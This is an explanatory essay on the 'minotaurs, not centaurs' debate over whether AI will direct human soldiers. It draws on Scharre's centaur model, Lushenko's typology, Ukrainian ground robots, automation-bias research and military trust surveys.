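# "Minotaurs, not centaurs": the argument that AI will direct human soldiers

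## What is a minotaur team, and how does it differ from a centaur?

Manned-unmanned teaming is the military practice of having people and robots or AI systems work together on one task. For example, a fighter pilot may fly alongside a pilotless escort aircraft, or an infantry unit may send a small robotic vehicle ahead of it. Most military writing on the subject assumes that the human leads. This arrangement is usually called "centaur warfighting", after the creature of Greek myth with a man's head and torso and a horse's body.

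In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predicted that many teams will have AI directing people, rather than people directing AI. They call these teams minotaurs, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body. Their article appeared in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. They argue that AI is already better at the thinking that war requires than robots are at the lifting, climbing and loading, so a machine can replace the person giving directions sooner than the person carrying the shells. They add that commanders will often have moral reasons to accept this, because quicker decisions may save the lives of their own troops.

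The prediction covers "key domains" of war, chiefly on land and at sea. In the US Army War College podcast episode *AI* (2023), Sparrow expected robots to do all the fighting in space, and said the future would include both centaurs and minotaurs.

### Scharre's centaur

The centaur is Paul Scharre's idea. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input). He described the idea in an article, "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation", in the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal*, volume 30, number 1 (2016), and again in a book, *Army of None* (2018). The "false choice" is between having a human decide and having a machine decide. Scharre would rather split the decision into parts and give each part to whichever does it better.

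What each does better was already clear to Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*. Machines win on speed, on precision and on repetitive work in fairly orderly surroundings. They are also "brittle": push them outside the conditions their programmers allowed for and they fail, often badly. People are slower and less exact, but they cope with ambiguity and with situations that nobody planned for. The case for teams follows from the mismatch. If people and machines tend to fail in different places, each can catch errors that the other would let through, and the pair should beat either one alone. (Scharre took the word from chess, where pairs of this kind were for a time the strongest players. The phrase "centaur warfighting" was in circulation by November 2015, when Scharre's press note *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) explained it to journalists.)

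According to the 2015 essay, these limits of machines would hold "barring major advances" in computing methods such as neural networks. Those advances came, and in the 2023 podcast Scharre said that the previous year or two of progress had surprised him. The centaur idea was therefore a claim about the weaknesses machines had at the time and a recommendation about what to do while they had them, not a claim that people will always add something.

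Scharre also distinguishes three jobs a person may do when a weapon fires. An essential operator does something the weapon cannot work without, such as holding a laser on the target. A fail-safe watches a weapon that could work alone and steps in when it goes wrong. A moral agent judges whether the use of force is right. According to Scharre, engineers can automate the operator's job fairly easily, but automating the other two would take large leaps in AI.

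His standard example is the US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, or C-RAM, which protects bases with a fast-firing Gatling gun controlled by radar and a computer. The radar detects and tracks incoming rounds, and the computer marks where friendly aircraft are flying so that the gun will not fire into those areas. The system aims the gun and could fire it without human help, but US doctrine requires an operator's permission. The operator's only job is to check that the object really is a rocket or a shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and then to press a button.

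That puts the operator "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot act without a human's input. With a human "on the loop", the system acts unless the human intervenes, so it will fire even if the operator is unsure, distracted or out of time. Scharre prefers to keep humans in the loop when there is time, but accepts that having them on the loop may become more common, and even necessary, as fighting speeds up. Sparrow and Henschke read him as counting teams with even more distant supervision as centaurs, which they call a generous view of what it takes for a human to be in charge. They think many teams will fail even that test, and suspect that C-RAM itself may be one of them.

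### Control, supervision and command

"Minotaurs, not centaurs" defines a minotaur team as humans under the "control, supervision, or command" of AI. It uses the same terms for a centaur, in which humans control, supervise or command machines. The paper does not define the three terms separately, but readers can tell them apart from its examples.

When a machine controls people, it decides the action itself and they supply the labour to complete it. The paper's example is a gun that people haul and load while a computer aims and fires it. When a machine supervises people, they do the job while it monitors and corrects them. The paper's closest example is civilian. Company software monitors long-haul truck drivers' speed, route and driving, and sometimes penalises them automatically. When a machine commands people, it sets a goal and leaves them to work out how to reach it, as with an infantry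 squad that spends most of its time on objectives an AI has chosen.

Grouping the three makes the prediction easier to satisfy. A soldier under command keeps a good deal of discretion, such as choosing the path up a ridge he has been told to take, while a loader under control keeps almost none. Evidence that computers now aim guns is therefore weak evidence that they will soon lead platoons. Not every machine that tells a soldier what to do should count as making a minotaur team, either. A ballistic computer gives a crew the gun elevation they need to use, but if a person chose the target, the computer is doing arithmetic on that person's behalf. The most important factor in the article's military examples is who picks the targets and the goals.

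"Minotaurs, not centaurs" distinguishes the two kinds of team by who makes the decisions in practice, not by formal rank or what the software is called. Even if an army calls its program an assistant and requires a human to make every decision, the machine may still be in charge if nobody ever overrules it. On the podcast, Sparrow said that one need not look for "explicit hierarchies or acknowledged hierarchies", only at how the systems operate. To classify a team, one would therefore have to know how often the human disagrees with the machine, whether there is time to disagree, and whose view prevails.

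Scharre called the article "a great paper" and treated the minotaur as a warning about something that "presumably" nobody wants. He asked how militaries could make sure that people keep the decisions they ought to keep. He emphasized that a military decides how to use a technology, while Sparrow emphasized that an army may have little choice left if its enemy fights well under AI command.

### Where does the team end?

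Near the end of their article, Sparrow and Henschke write that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is "undoubtedly overdrawn". Whether a particular team is a minotaur or a centaur depends, they say, on the level of analysis, and the answer can change with where one draws the boundary of the team.

For example, a howitzer crew might tow the gun into position, carry the shells and load them, while software combines data from drones and radars, ranks the targets it finds and sends them to the gun one at a time. An officer would have set the area to search and the kinds of vehicle to look for, and could switch the software off.

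Whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur can depend on who and what is counted as part of it. A gun crew and its gun, taken alone, are people operating a machine, as gunners always have. If the team also includes the software, and the software picks every target the crew fires at, the team is a minotaur, very close to the artillery case in the article. If it also includes the officer, a human heads the team, which makes it a centaur. The team can be widened further. If the officer gets missions from an AI general, the team that includes the general is a minotaur, and if elected politicians set that AI's war aims, as the article presumes they would, the team that includes them is a centaur.

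The test of who decides in practice applies at every level of the team, not only at the gun. If the officer at the head of the team chose the search area because the software recommended it, and targets now go out faster than anyone could read them, the wider team may be a minotaur too.

The distinction is still meaningful even though the label depends on where the team's boundary is drawn. Some human stands at the top of any army, so a wide enough boundary turns nearly every team into a centaur. But moving the boundary changes the question without changing the facts. In the example, a program decides which target the crew fires at, and an officer decides where the program may look. Both statements stay true wherever the boundary is drawn. "Minotaur" is a relative term, like "superior" in military rank, where a sergeant is a superior to the squad and a subordinate to the lieutenant. It has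 a definite meaning only when the level of command, and preferably the particular decision, is specified.

A statement such as "future wars will be fought by minotaurs" is incomplete unless it specifies the level of command. Part of the disagreement with Scharre also disappears, because in 2015 he expected people to remain in command "at the mission level" while giving up many of the tasks below it, and Sparrow and Henschke are mostly describing what happens below that level. Both accounts could be right about the same howitzer. The remaining dispute is about how far up the hierarchy machines will make the decisions, and whether the humans above them will have any real control over what happens below. The experience of the lowest-ranking soldiers also matters, because a loader whom a program sends under fire may take little comfort in knowing that a colonel configured it. Sparrow and Henschke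 make a similar point when they say that the ethical questions look different once one admits that some people are effectively under a machine's command, even if other people command the machine.

"Minotaurs, not centaurs" stretches the term too far in one case, when it suggests that many "autonomous" weapons are really the heads of minotaurs, with the people who load, repair and maintain them as the body. Looking after a machine is different from taking directions from it. Grooms feed and shoe a horse on a schedule largely set by the horse's needs, but the horse does not command them. If a maintenance crew follows a human officer's orders, it doesn't fit the definition of a minotaur, which depends on the machine controlling, supervising or commanding people. The label fits better where the weapon's own software directs what the crew loads and when.

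### Lushenko's four types

A later scheme includes the level of command in its names for types of AI-enabled warfare. Paul Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, November 2023) sorts these types by whether the AI works on tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines have oversight.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
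|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic warfare | "AI-general" or "singleton" warfare |

In mosaic warfare, people keep overall supervision while algorithms forecast what the enemy may do and propose strategies. In singleton warfare, the machine shapes the strategy itself. Earlier that year, Ben Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) had used the word "singleton" in military writing for a possible future AI. Sparrow and Henschke also describe an AI serving as a general officer, which they call the "ultimate" minotaur. They treat it as the same relation between machines and soldiers, extended to the top of the force, whereas Lushenko uses "minotaur" only for the battlefield and treats machine strategy as a separate kind of war.

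Lushenko's version has the advantage of a clear boundary. Lushenko also used it in an experiment that gave officers at two US war colleges randomly assigned scenarios and had them rate their trust and support from one to five. Officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other three types, and they supported it more than they trusted it. They trusted singleton warfare least, so they seem to react differently to machine oversight at the two levels.

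The term "machine oversight" is a weak point because it covers two different things. Lushenko illustrates the low-human-oversight end of the scale with "killer robots", weapons with the human off the loop, but then defines minotaur warfare as machine control of humans in combat. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own fits the first description but not the second, because it controls no humans. An officer who supports "minotaur warfare" in a survey might have had such a drone in mind, which is much easier to support than taking orders from a program.

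Alejandro Jadad's *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) extends the term from the military to civilian organisations, such as a hospital where AI sets the default order in which patients are seen and clinicians have only limited power to override it.

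## Why would machines do the thinking and people the physical work?

Sparrow and Henschke do not number the premises of their forecast, but the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. AI does the cognitive tasks of war, such as finding targets and planning routes, better than robots do the bodily ones, such as moving shells and clearing buildings.
2. AI is improving faster than robotics.
3. Machines will therefore replace people in directing roles before they replace them in physical ones.
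4. New technology speeds up combat, which leaves people less time to decide.
5. Forces that hand decisions to AI will beat forces that don't, so rivals will have to copy them.

For the minotaur forecast to come true, AI has to make better decisions than people while robots are still worse than people at hauling and loading. It isn't enough for AI to be more advanced than robotics, because if a program still picked worse targets than a sergeant, an army would keep the sergeant.

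### Warehouses, trucks and drones

The researchers who proposed AI's founding workshop, at Dartmouth College, hoped that a group of scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract concepts in one summer. Those problems were hard, but it turned out to be even harder to make machines see, move about and handle objects, which children and animals do without effort. Sparrow and Henschke think this is still true and already shows in the world of work.

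Sparrow and Henschke's main example is Amazon's warehouses. Algorithms decide which goods to ship and how, and a handheld device shows each worker what to fetch and where it is. The software stores goods wherever that will shorten later trips, instead of in fixed places, so workers could not find anything without the device. Increasingly, robots bring the bins to a table, where a person takes out the goods and packs them. Software now also assigns loads and routes in long-haul trucking. Sparrow and Henschke think teams in which machines direct people spread mostly because the alternatives, such as self-driving trucks, were less feasible, and partly because these teams reduce road deaths.

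These cases show that minotaur teams can work, and military stores and supply depots may well copy them. They are weaker evidence about combat, because Amazon owns the building, knows where everything is and has no opponent trying to disrupt its work.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that combat is easier for robots in the air than on the ground, and they think the success of drones has misled people about robots in general. An aircraft has little to bump into and nothing to pick up. On land, a robot has to cross mud, snow and rubble, judging at each step what will bear its weight and who might be watching. Robots would have similar trouble below deck on a ship, where people load weapons and service engines, but software could already plan the ship's route and rank its targets. On the US Army War College podcast, Sparrow imagined a mechanic on a submarine who greases the engines and reloads the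 torpedoes while a computer decides what to attack.

Sparrow and Henschke argue that context can make it easier for machines to choose targets lawfully, although the need to understand context may make this look like the harder job. In some areas every tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, and existing software can distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle.

### Speed and competition

The premise about speed is more than twenty years old. According to Sparrow and Henschke, Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* that AI would speed up battle until militaries might have little alternative to handing many decisions to machines. Military writers describe fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), in which the faster side has an advantage. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes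 an extreme case, "hyperwar", in which human decision-making might be almost entirely absent from the cycle.

The premises about speed and physical work are both plausible, but they tend to hold in different situations. When a battery has seconds to shoot down a missile, people are too slow to decide, but they also do no physical work in those seconds. Infantry crossing a wood on foot do nearly all the physical work, but the fight moves at walking pace, so a decision that arrives ten seconds sooner may change little. The forecast is strongest where targets appear only briefly and people still have to move heavy things by hand, as with artillery and warships. It is weaker for infantry squads, which also feature in the article.

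The argument also relies on competition. *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, a summary from Sparrow's own university, Monash, says that people led by AI are likely to beat robots led by people. Sparrow and Henschke infer this from the premises about speed and skill, not from trials of one kind of team against the other.

Scharre replied on the podcast that armies choose whether to adopt a technology, and often choose slowly. China and the United States use facial recognition very differently, though the technology is available to both. Sailors resisted steam engines because they thought of a sailor as someone who climbed masts. Scharre put AI's share of the Pentagon's budget in 2023 at about 1 percent, despite a former defence secretary's testimony that it was the top priority. He also suspected that officers would welcome a machine with fast reactions but distrust one whose odd moves proved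 useful only later. Sparrow had seen the same reluctance. When he asked people who said that AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said yes.

But Sparrow expected armies to be quick to adopt anything that saves their own soldiers' lives, such as software that assesses threats. He also pointed out that an army may hand over command to AI because of what it thinks the enemy is doing. If so, a race could start before anyone knows whether AI command works.

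In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, disputes the link between better AI and victory. He points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had far more advanced forces and still did not win decisively. This is a good objection to the claim that the side with the better AI will win the war. It is a weaker objection to the forecast that AI will direct human soldiers, because armies also copy methods that win battles, and a general who is losing battles will copy them before the war is decided.

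### Can robots now do the physical work?

Sparrow's 2023 claim that a robot "simply can't" empty a wastepaper basket on request is out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In the warehouse example, people do this kind of work.

A production line is still an easy place for a robot to work, with a flat floor, good lighting and someone nearby to help when a part falls. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, none of which involved enemy fire.

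The evidence on using robots over rough ground under fire comes from Ukraine. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported that ground robot missions rose fourfold, from 7,511 in January 2026 to more than 30,000 in October. The count includes supply runs and casualty evacuations.

Probably few of those robots were driving themselves. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, described one that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, but it followed a route that soldiers had already scanned, and its crew watched for mines and Russian drones along the way. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported a longer operation that the manufacturer, Tencore, called the first of its kind in the world. In November the company had said only that its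 first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first. Tencore was still announcing AI driving as a first in December, so people were presumably steering most of October's missions by remote control.

Attacking is harder for ground robots than carrying supplies. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the all-robot assault. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* traces the story to Russian sources, who had a reason to report a failure. Axe expected later attempts to do better because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

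Armies also fall back on soldiers when robots run out. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reported a Ukrainian claim that such losses were forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. The 4,000 figure is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for all the years since 2022 was 3,213.

This evidence is awkward for the forecast. Robots still aren't good at crossing rough ground by themselves, but a remote driver with a video link can supply the judgement about mud and rubble that they lack. The result is a centaur, with a human head directing a robot body, in the land war where Sparrow and Henschke expected minotaurs. Armies, unlike Amazon, also have a reason to accept clumsy robots. A warehouse robot has to compete with a worker's wages, but a supply robot that often fails to arrive may still be better than having a driver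 killed.

People still load these robots by hand, though, and the missions that Farrell counted provide little evidence about whether a robot could operate a howitzer or repair an engine under fire. Either a person or software could also choose the mission for a remotely driven robot. If software picks the destination and a soldier steers the robot there, the soldier is still following a machine's directions, but from a safer place.

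Better robots could weaken the case for minotaurs, since an army that can automate the loader no longer needs a person working under the machine. Sparrow and Henschke favour serious investment in robotics for any society that wants to avoid minotaurs, but they warn that it could backfire, because software good enough to cope with the physical world might also be good enough to run a campaign. That risk depends on the kind of software. A program that follows a scanned track through a field brings machines no closer to commanding an army. The humanoid test is more worrying because it used general-purpose models, which can also draft a plan of attack. Where progress in robotics comes from models of that kind, machines get better at planning as well as physical work.

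Better robots would shorten the minotaur stage, in which machines direct people, but would not bring back the centaur, in which people direct machines. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* predicts that machines will replace officers before loaders, so the minotaur would last only until machines replace the loaders too. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* forecasts what comes later, with people first supervising machines that make more of the decisions and then dropping out altogether.

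### From chess to an AI general

On the podcast, Scharre granted much of the forecast. He agreed that machines had turned out worse at physical work and better at office work than people had expected, and he took the history of chess as a warning about his own model. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in the 1990s, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a pair, and Scharre took the word "centaur" from it. Those pairs are no longer the strongest players, because chess programs are now so strong that, in Scharre's words, "the human just gets in the way." Kasparov has since described the human as a shepherd who chooses which program to use for which job and then leaves it to play.

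The centaur model assumes that a person improves the machine's decisions, which stopped being true in chess. Scharre added that programs had reached human level or better in *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*, video games in which players command units in real time. Both sides have the same units, so a program wins by how it processes information and makes decisions, which is close to what armies mean by command. The programs are so good at moving small units that developers slow them down to test their longer-term planning.

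Sparrow and Henschke use games to argue that an AI general is possible. A program can play a game repeatedly and learn from each result. If war consisted of moving units on a screen to maximise a score, they say, machines would already command better than people. The obstacle is that real weapons, units and terrain, including the people who live on it, are difficult to represent in a simulation. Once simulations represent real operations accurately, a program could train in them as it trains in chess, and armies might then have to hand over command to win.

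That condition is very hard to meet, because a program trained in a flawed simulation learns to fight a war that differs from the real one. The AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated combat, gave a small example. According to a note in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023), a simpler threat later fooled the program because it had adapted to complicated ones. An enemy general will also look for moves that the simulation left out, whereas a chess program's opponent has to obey the rules of chess. Sparrow himself worried about how anyone would know that such a system was reliable enough to use.

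Lower-ranking AI may not have to wait for perfect simulations. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several possible courses of action for a commander. A tool like this only has to produce better options than a tired staff would in the same hour. (Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, still considers human judgement indispensable.)

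### Does command need a judgement that AI lacks?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, scholars of international relations, think that more data and computing power will never produce an AI commander. They argue that machine learning can only do induction, that war requires abduction, and that neither can replace the other. Induction generalises from past cases. For example, units that went silent before usually attacked the next day, so this one probably will. Abduction guesses at an explanation for the current evidence. If this unit has gone silent and its bridging equipment has moved west, perhaps it means to cross the river where nobody expects it. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* endorses their view and applies it to generative AI.

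They say the biggest obstacle is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly, and they cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can be made complex enough to raise such problems. This doesn't seem to me to count against machines in particular, since no officer can solve every instance either, and a commander only has to do better than the enemy.

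Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 exercise at the US Army War College in which Army strategists in training used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help plan a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the model never raised it. The facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not reason abductively, but the students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise shows an experienced person outdoing both the novices and the model. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026.

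Newer models have done things that are hard to describe as repeating past patterns. In December 2026 an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old mathematical question, by constructing a counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Mathematicians had built counterexamples in other kinds of space decades earlier, but not in a Hilbert space, the kind the open question was about. Hunter and Bowen's claim that machine learning cannot go beyond induction therefore looks wrong, at least as a claim about all such systems. However, a computer can check a proof before anyone relies on it, whereas a commander has no such check on a guess about the river and may discover a mistake only when the enemy crosses.

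Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay make an objection that depends less on what AI cannot do. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, and again Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, separate prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether the shape under the trees is a tank. Judgement settles what matters and how much, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the farmhouse beside it. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Likewise, they argue, when AI makes predictions cheap, armies will make many more of them and need more human judgement to use them. How far a machine can take over depends on the data and on how hard the judgement is:

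| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Automation works well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They expect most of war to involve poor data and difficult judgements. An intelligent enemy will also try to keep it that way. If the AI is good at finding tanks, for example, the enemy may stop using them. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army monograph, similarly denies that replacing military judgement with faster computation will give an army the advantage.

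Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that if people can specify their judgement in advance, a machine can apply it to any number of cases, and decisions then move to the top of the organisation. For example, one officer could decide that every tank in a valley is a target, and software would direct fifty gun crews accordingly. At the level of the crews, this is a minotaur team. Where nobody can specify the judgement in advance, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect even junior soldiers to make more decisions of political weight. They therefore disagree with Sparrow and Henschke largely about how much of a battle an officer can settle beforehand, which may be a lot at sea but very little in a town full of civilians.

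Current models probably strengthen Sparrow and Henschke's argument relative to Goldfarb and Lindsay's, which was about systems that needed precisely defined conditions. A language model can take a page of ordinary prose about what the commander wants and why, and apply it to a case the page does not mention, though not always well. It still cannot settle what Lindsay calls the hardest judgement, what is worth killing and dying for. But a minotaur team does not need it to, since Sparrow and Henschke assume that civilian leaders would set the aims of even an AI general. Human judgement could become more valuable at headquarters and less needed in a gun crew.

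## When does a machine's advice become an order?

Armies usually introduce AI as a decision-support system, which is software that recommends a target, plan or action for a person to accept or reject. The person is formally in charge, but Sparrow and Henschke expect this to change in practice even if nobody changes the rules. One of their examples is the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a mixed-reality headset that the US Army was developing for infantry squads when they wrote. In January 2022 the Army asked companies about adding target detection, tactical predictions and an "AI-enabled digital battlefield assistant". Sparrow and Henschke think soldiers would go against the assistant's advice so rarely that it would eventually have the force of orders.

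They give two reasons for this. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. The other is that the machine may have better information. A soldier sees one street, while the software may combine images from drones, satellites and other soldiers' helmet cameras. Once such software is good enough, a soldier who overrides it puts the whole squad at risk and may be wrong to do so.

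Anyone who wants to avoid minotaurs can use training to reduce automation bias, because it is a mistake. But deference is justified if the machine's advice really is better than a soldier's own judgment. Good training will then teach soldiers to follow that advice, and the best-trained army might become a minotaur first.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). But in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a new warning system that reported incoming American missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had time to question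 the alarm and had only one to assess.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a headset marks a man in a doorway as a threat, but the soldier wearing it thinks the man is harmless. The headset correctly identifies 95% of both threats and harmless people, and the soldier 80%. The soldier is equally likely to be wrong whether the headset is right or wrong.

Whether the soldier should believe the headset depends on how common threats are in the area:

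| Threats per 1,000 people | Threats that only the headset flags | Harmless people that only the headset flags | Chance that the man is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95 | 20 | 95 in 115, or about 83% |
| 100 | 19 | 36 | 19 in 55, or about 35% |

A headset that flags people as threats is probably right during an assault on a trench, but with the same accuracy it is probably wrong at a checkpoint where most people are farmers. If one person in ten at the checkpoint is a threat, the headset would have to be right more than 90% of the time, for threats and non-threats alike, before a person it flagged was more likely to be a threat than not.

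A soldier can also believe the headset's warning and still be wrong to shoot. If killing a harmless man is five times as bad as failing to shoot a real attacker, shooting makes sense only when the chance of a threat is above five in six, or 83.3%. The chance in the first row of the table is 82.6%, so even there the soldier should hold fire. Deference is easiest to justify when the machine advises caution. Taking cover does little harm if the warning is wrong, so a 35% chance of facing a gunman is reason enough to do it.

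These probabilities change if the soldier and the headset tend to make the same errors. Suppose the soldier is looking at the headset's blurred picture, so that both are wrong in 3% of cases instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. When they disagree, this slightly favours the headset, and the 35% in the second row rises to 49%. But when both call the man a threat, the chance that he is one falls from 89% to 74%. A person who sees only what the machine shows is therefore a poor check on it, and an army should not treat that person's approval as independent confirmation.

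An accuracy of 95% is also only an average. A soldier who can see that the supposed rifle is a camera tripod has much better evidence than usual, and should trust that evidence over the machine's advice. An enemy decoy that fools one headset will probably fool every headset in the army.

### Are C-RAM and the Phalanx already minotaurs?

Sparrow and Henschke are suspicious of C-RAM, the base-defence gun that needs an operator's permission to fire, and they have the same suspicion about the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects warships from missiles. They think automation bias makes the operators unlikely to contradict the computer. They give no figures on how often operators refuse to fire.

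Even a very low rate of refusal would not show that the operators were biased. Most objects falling towards a base under attack really are rockets or shells, so an alert operator would nearly always agree with the computer. A better test would feed false targets into the system during exercises and count how many the operators catch.

"Minotaur" may also be the wrong word for C-RAM. If the operator approves everything, the approval is a formality and the system is close to an autonomous weapon. The computer directs hardly any human labour beyond pressing the button. C-RAM is better described by Heidy Khlaaf's argument, written for the AI Now Institute, that the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice because often all that separates them is a human prone to automation bias.

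### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer, and the person could switch to it. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

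In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by looking carefully, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. By these measures the cadets had less automation bias than the civilians, but about the same algorithm aversion.

Those percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The researchers also analyzed only the trials with wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

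The figures for algorithm aversion are probably too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which would give about 519 easier trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of the cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and kept it.

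Across human and AI advisers, the cadets also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still going on (4.6%). Testing status made almost no difference to civilians, who switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it would be sensible. In the experiment, though, the "tested" advisers were no more likely to be right. An army might therefore increase its soldiers' deference to a system just by certifying it, even if that deference was unwarranted.

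This experiment tests automation bias rather than justified deference, because the AI had no better view of the aircraft than the cadets did and its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. The results are encouraging about automation bias, but they don't show how cadets would treat a system that can detect things they can't, such as what is behind the next building.

The experiment may also understate the bias, because no participants were tired or under fire. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system good enough for combat ought to be consistently accurate. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

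The experiment also does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the civilians, and were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%. The researchers adjusted for skill but could not separate the effect of training from the other ways West Point cadets differ from civilians.

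### What officers and cadets think of machine oversight

Trust surveys measure what military people would accept. In Lushenko's October 2023 survey at two US war colleges, support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5% higher than for a baseline scenario that specified neither the level of decision nor the kind of oversight. Trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight was 18.8% lower than the baseline. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace kinds of warfare they do not trust. If so, a machine's advice could gain the force of an order even if no one trusts the machine, because the institution has adopted it and expects officers to use it.

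Lushenko ran another experiment at the same colleges that month. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios that varied in several ways, including the AI's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest (0.59) for fully autonomous systems and highest (0.68) when people and machines shared control. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

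But these officers' trust depended much more on civilian deaths than on who was in control. Full autonomy lowered trust by only 0.09 compared with shared control, while the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. This fits Sparrow and Henschke's expectation that armies will accept machine direction if it saves lives.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at US universities. He reported for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the older officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

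Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024) asked cadets about minotaur warfare itself. Lushenko said in the podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* that the study had found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare". Their trust in it could match their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite the study, along with Lushenko's work on officers, as evidence that military people trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its use and oversight.

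These surveys all concern imagined systems, and none measured whether anyone would overrule a machine. A cadet may sincerely want a human in charge and still approve whatever the machine recommends.

### Who decides when armies use these systems?

Ukraine's GIS Arta pools battlefield data and recommends what to do with it. The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. It brought information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, instead of the hours or days it once took. On these accounts, both are decision-support systems, and people make the final choice.

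Even under that formal arrangement, people may approve recommendations without examining them closely. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. If the output was similar, each target got about a hundredth of the human attention, although much of the earlier work was presumably clerical.

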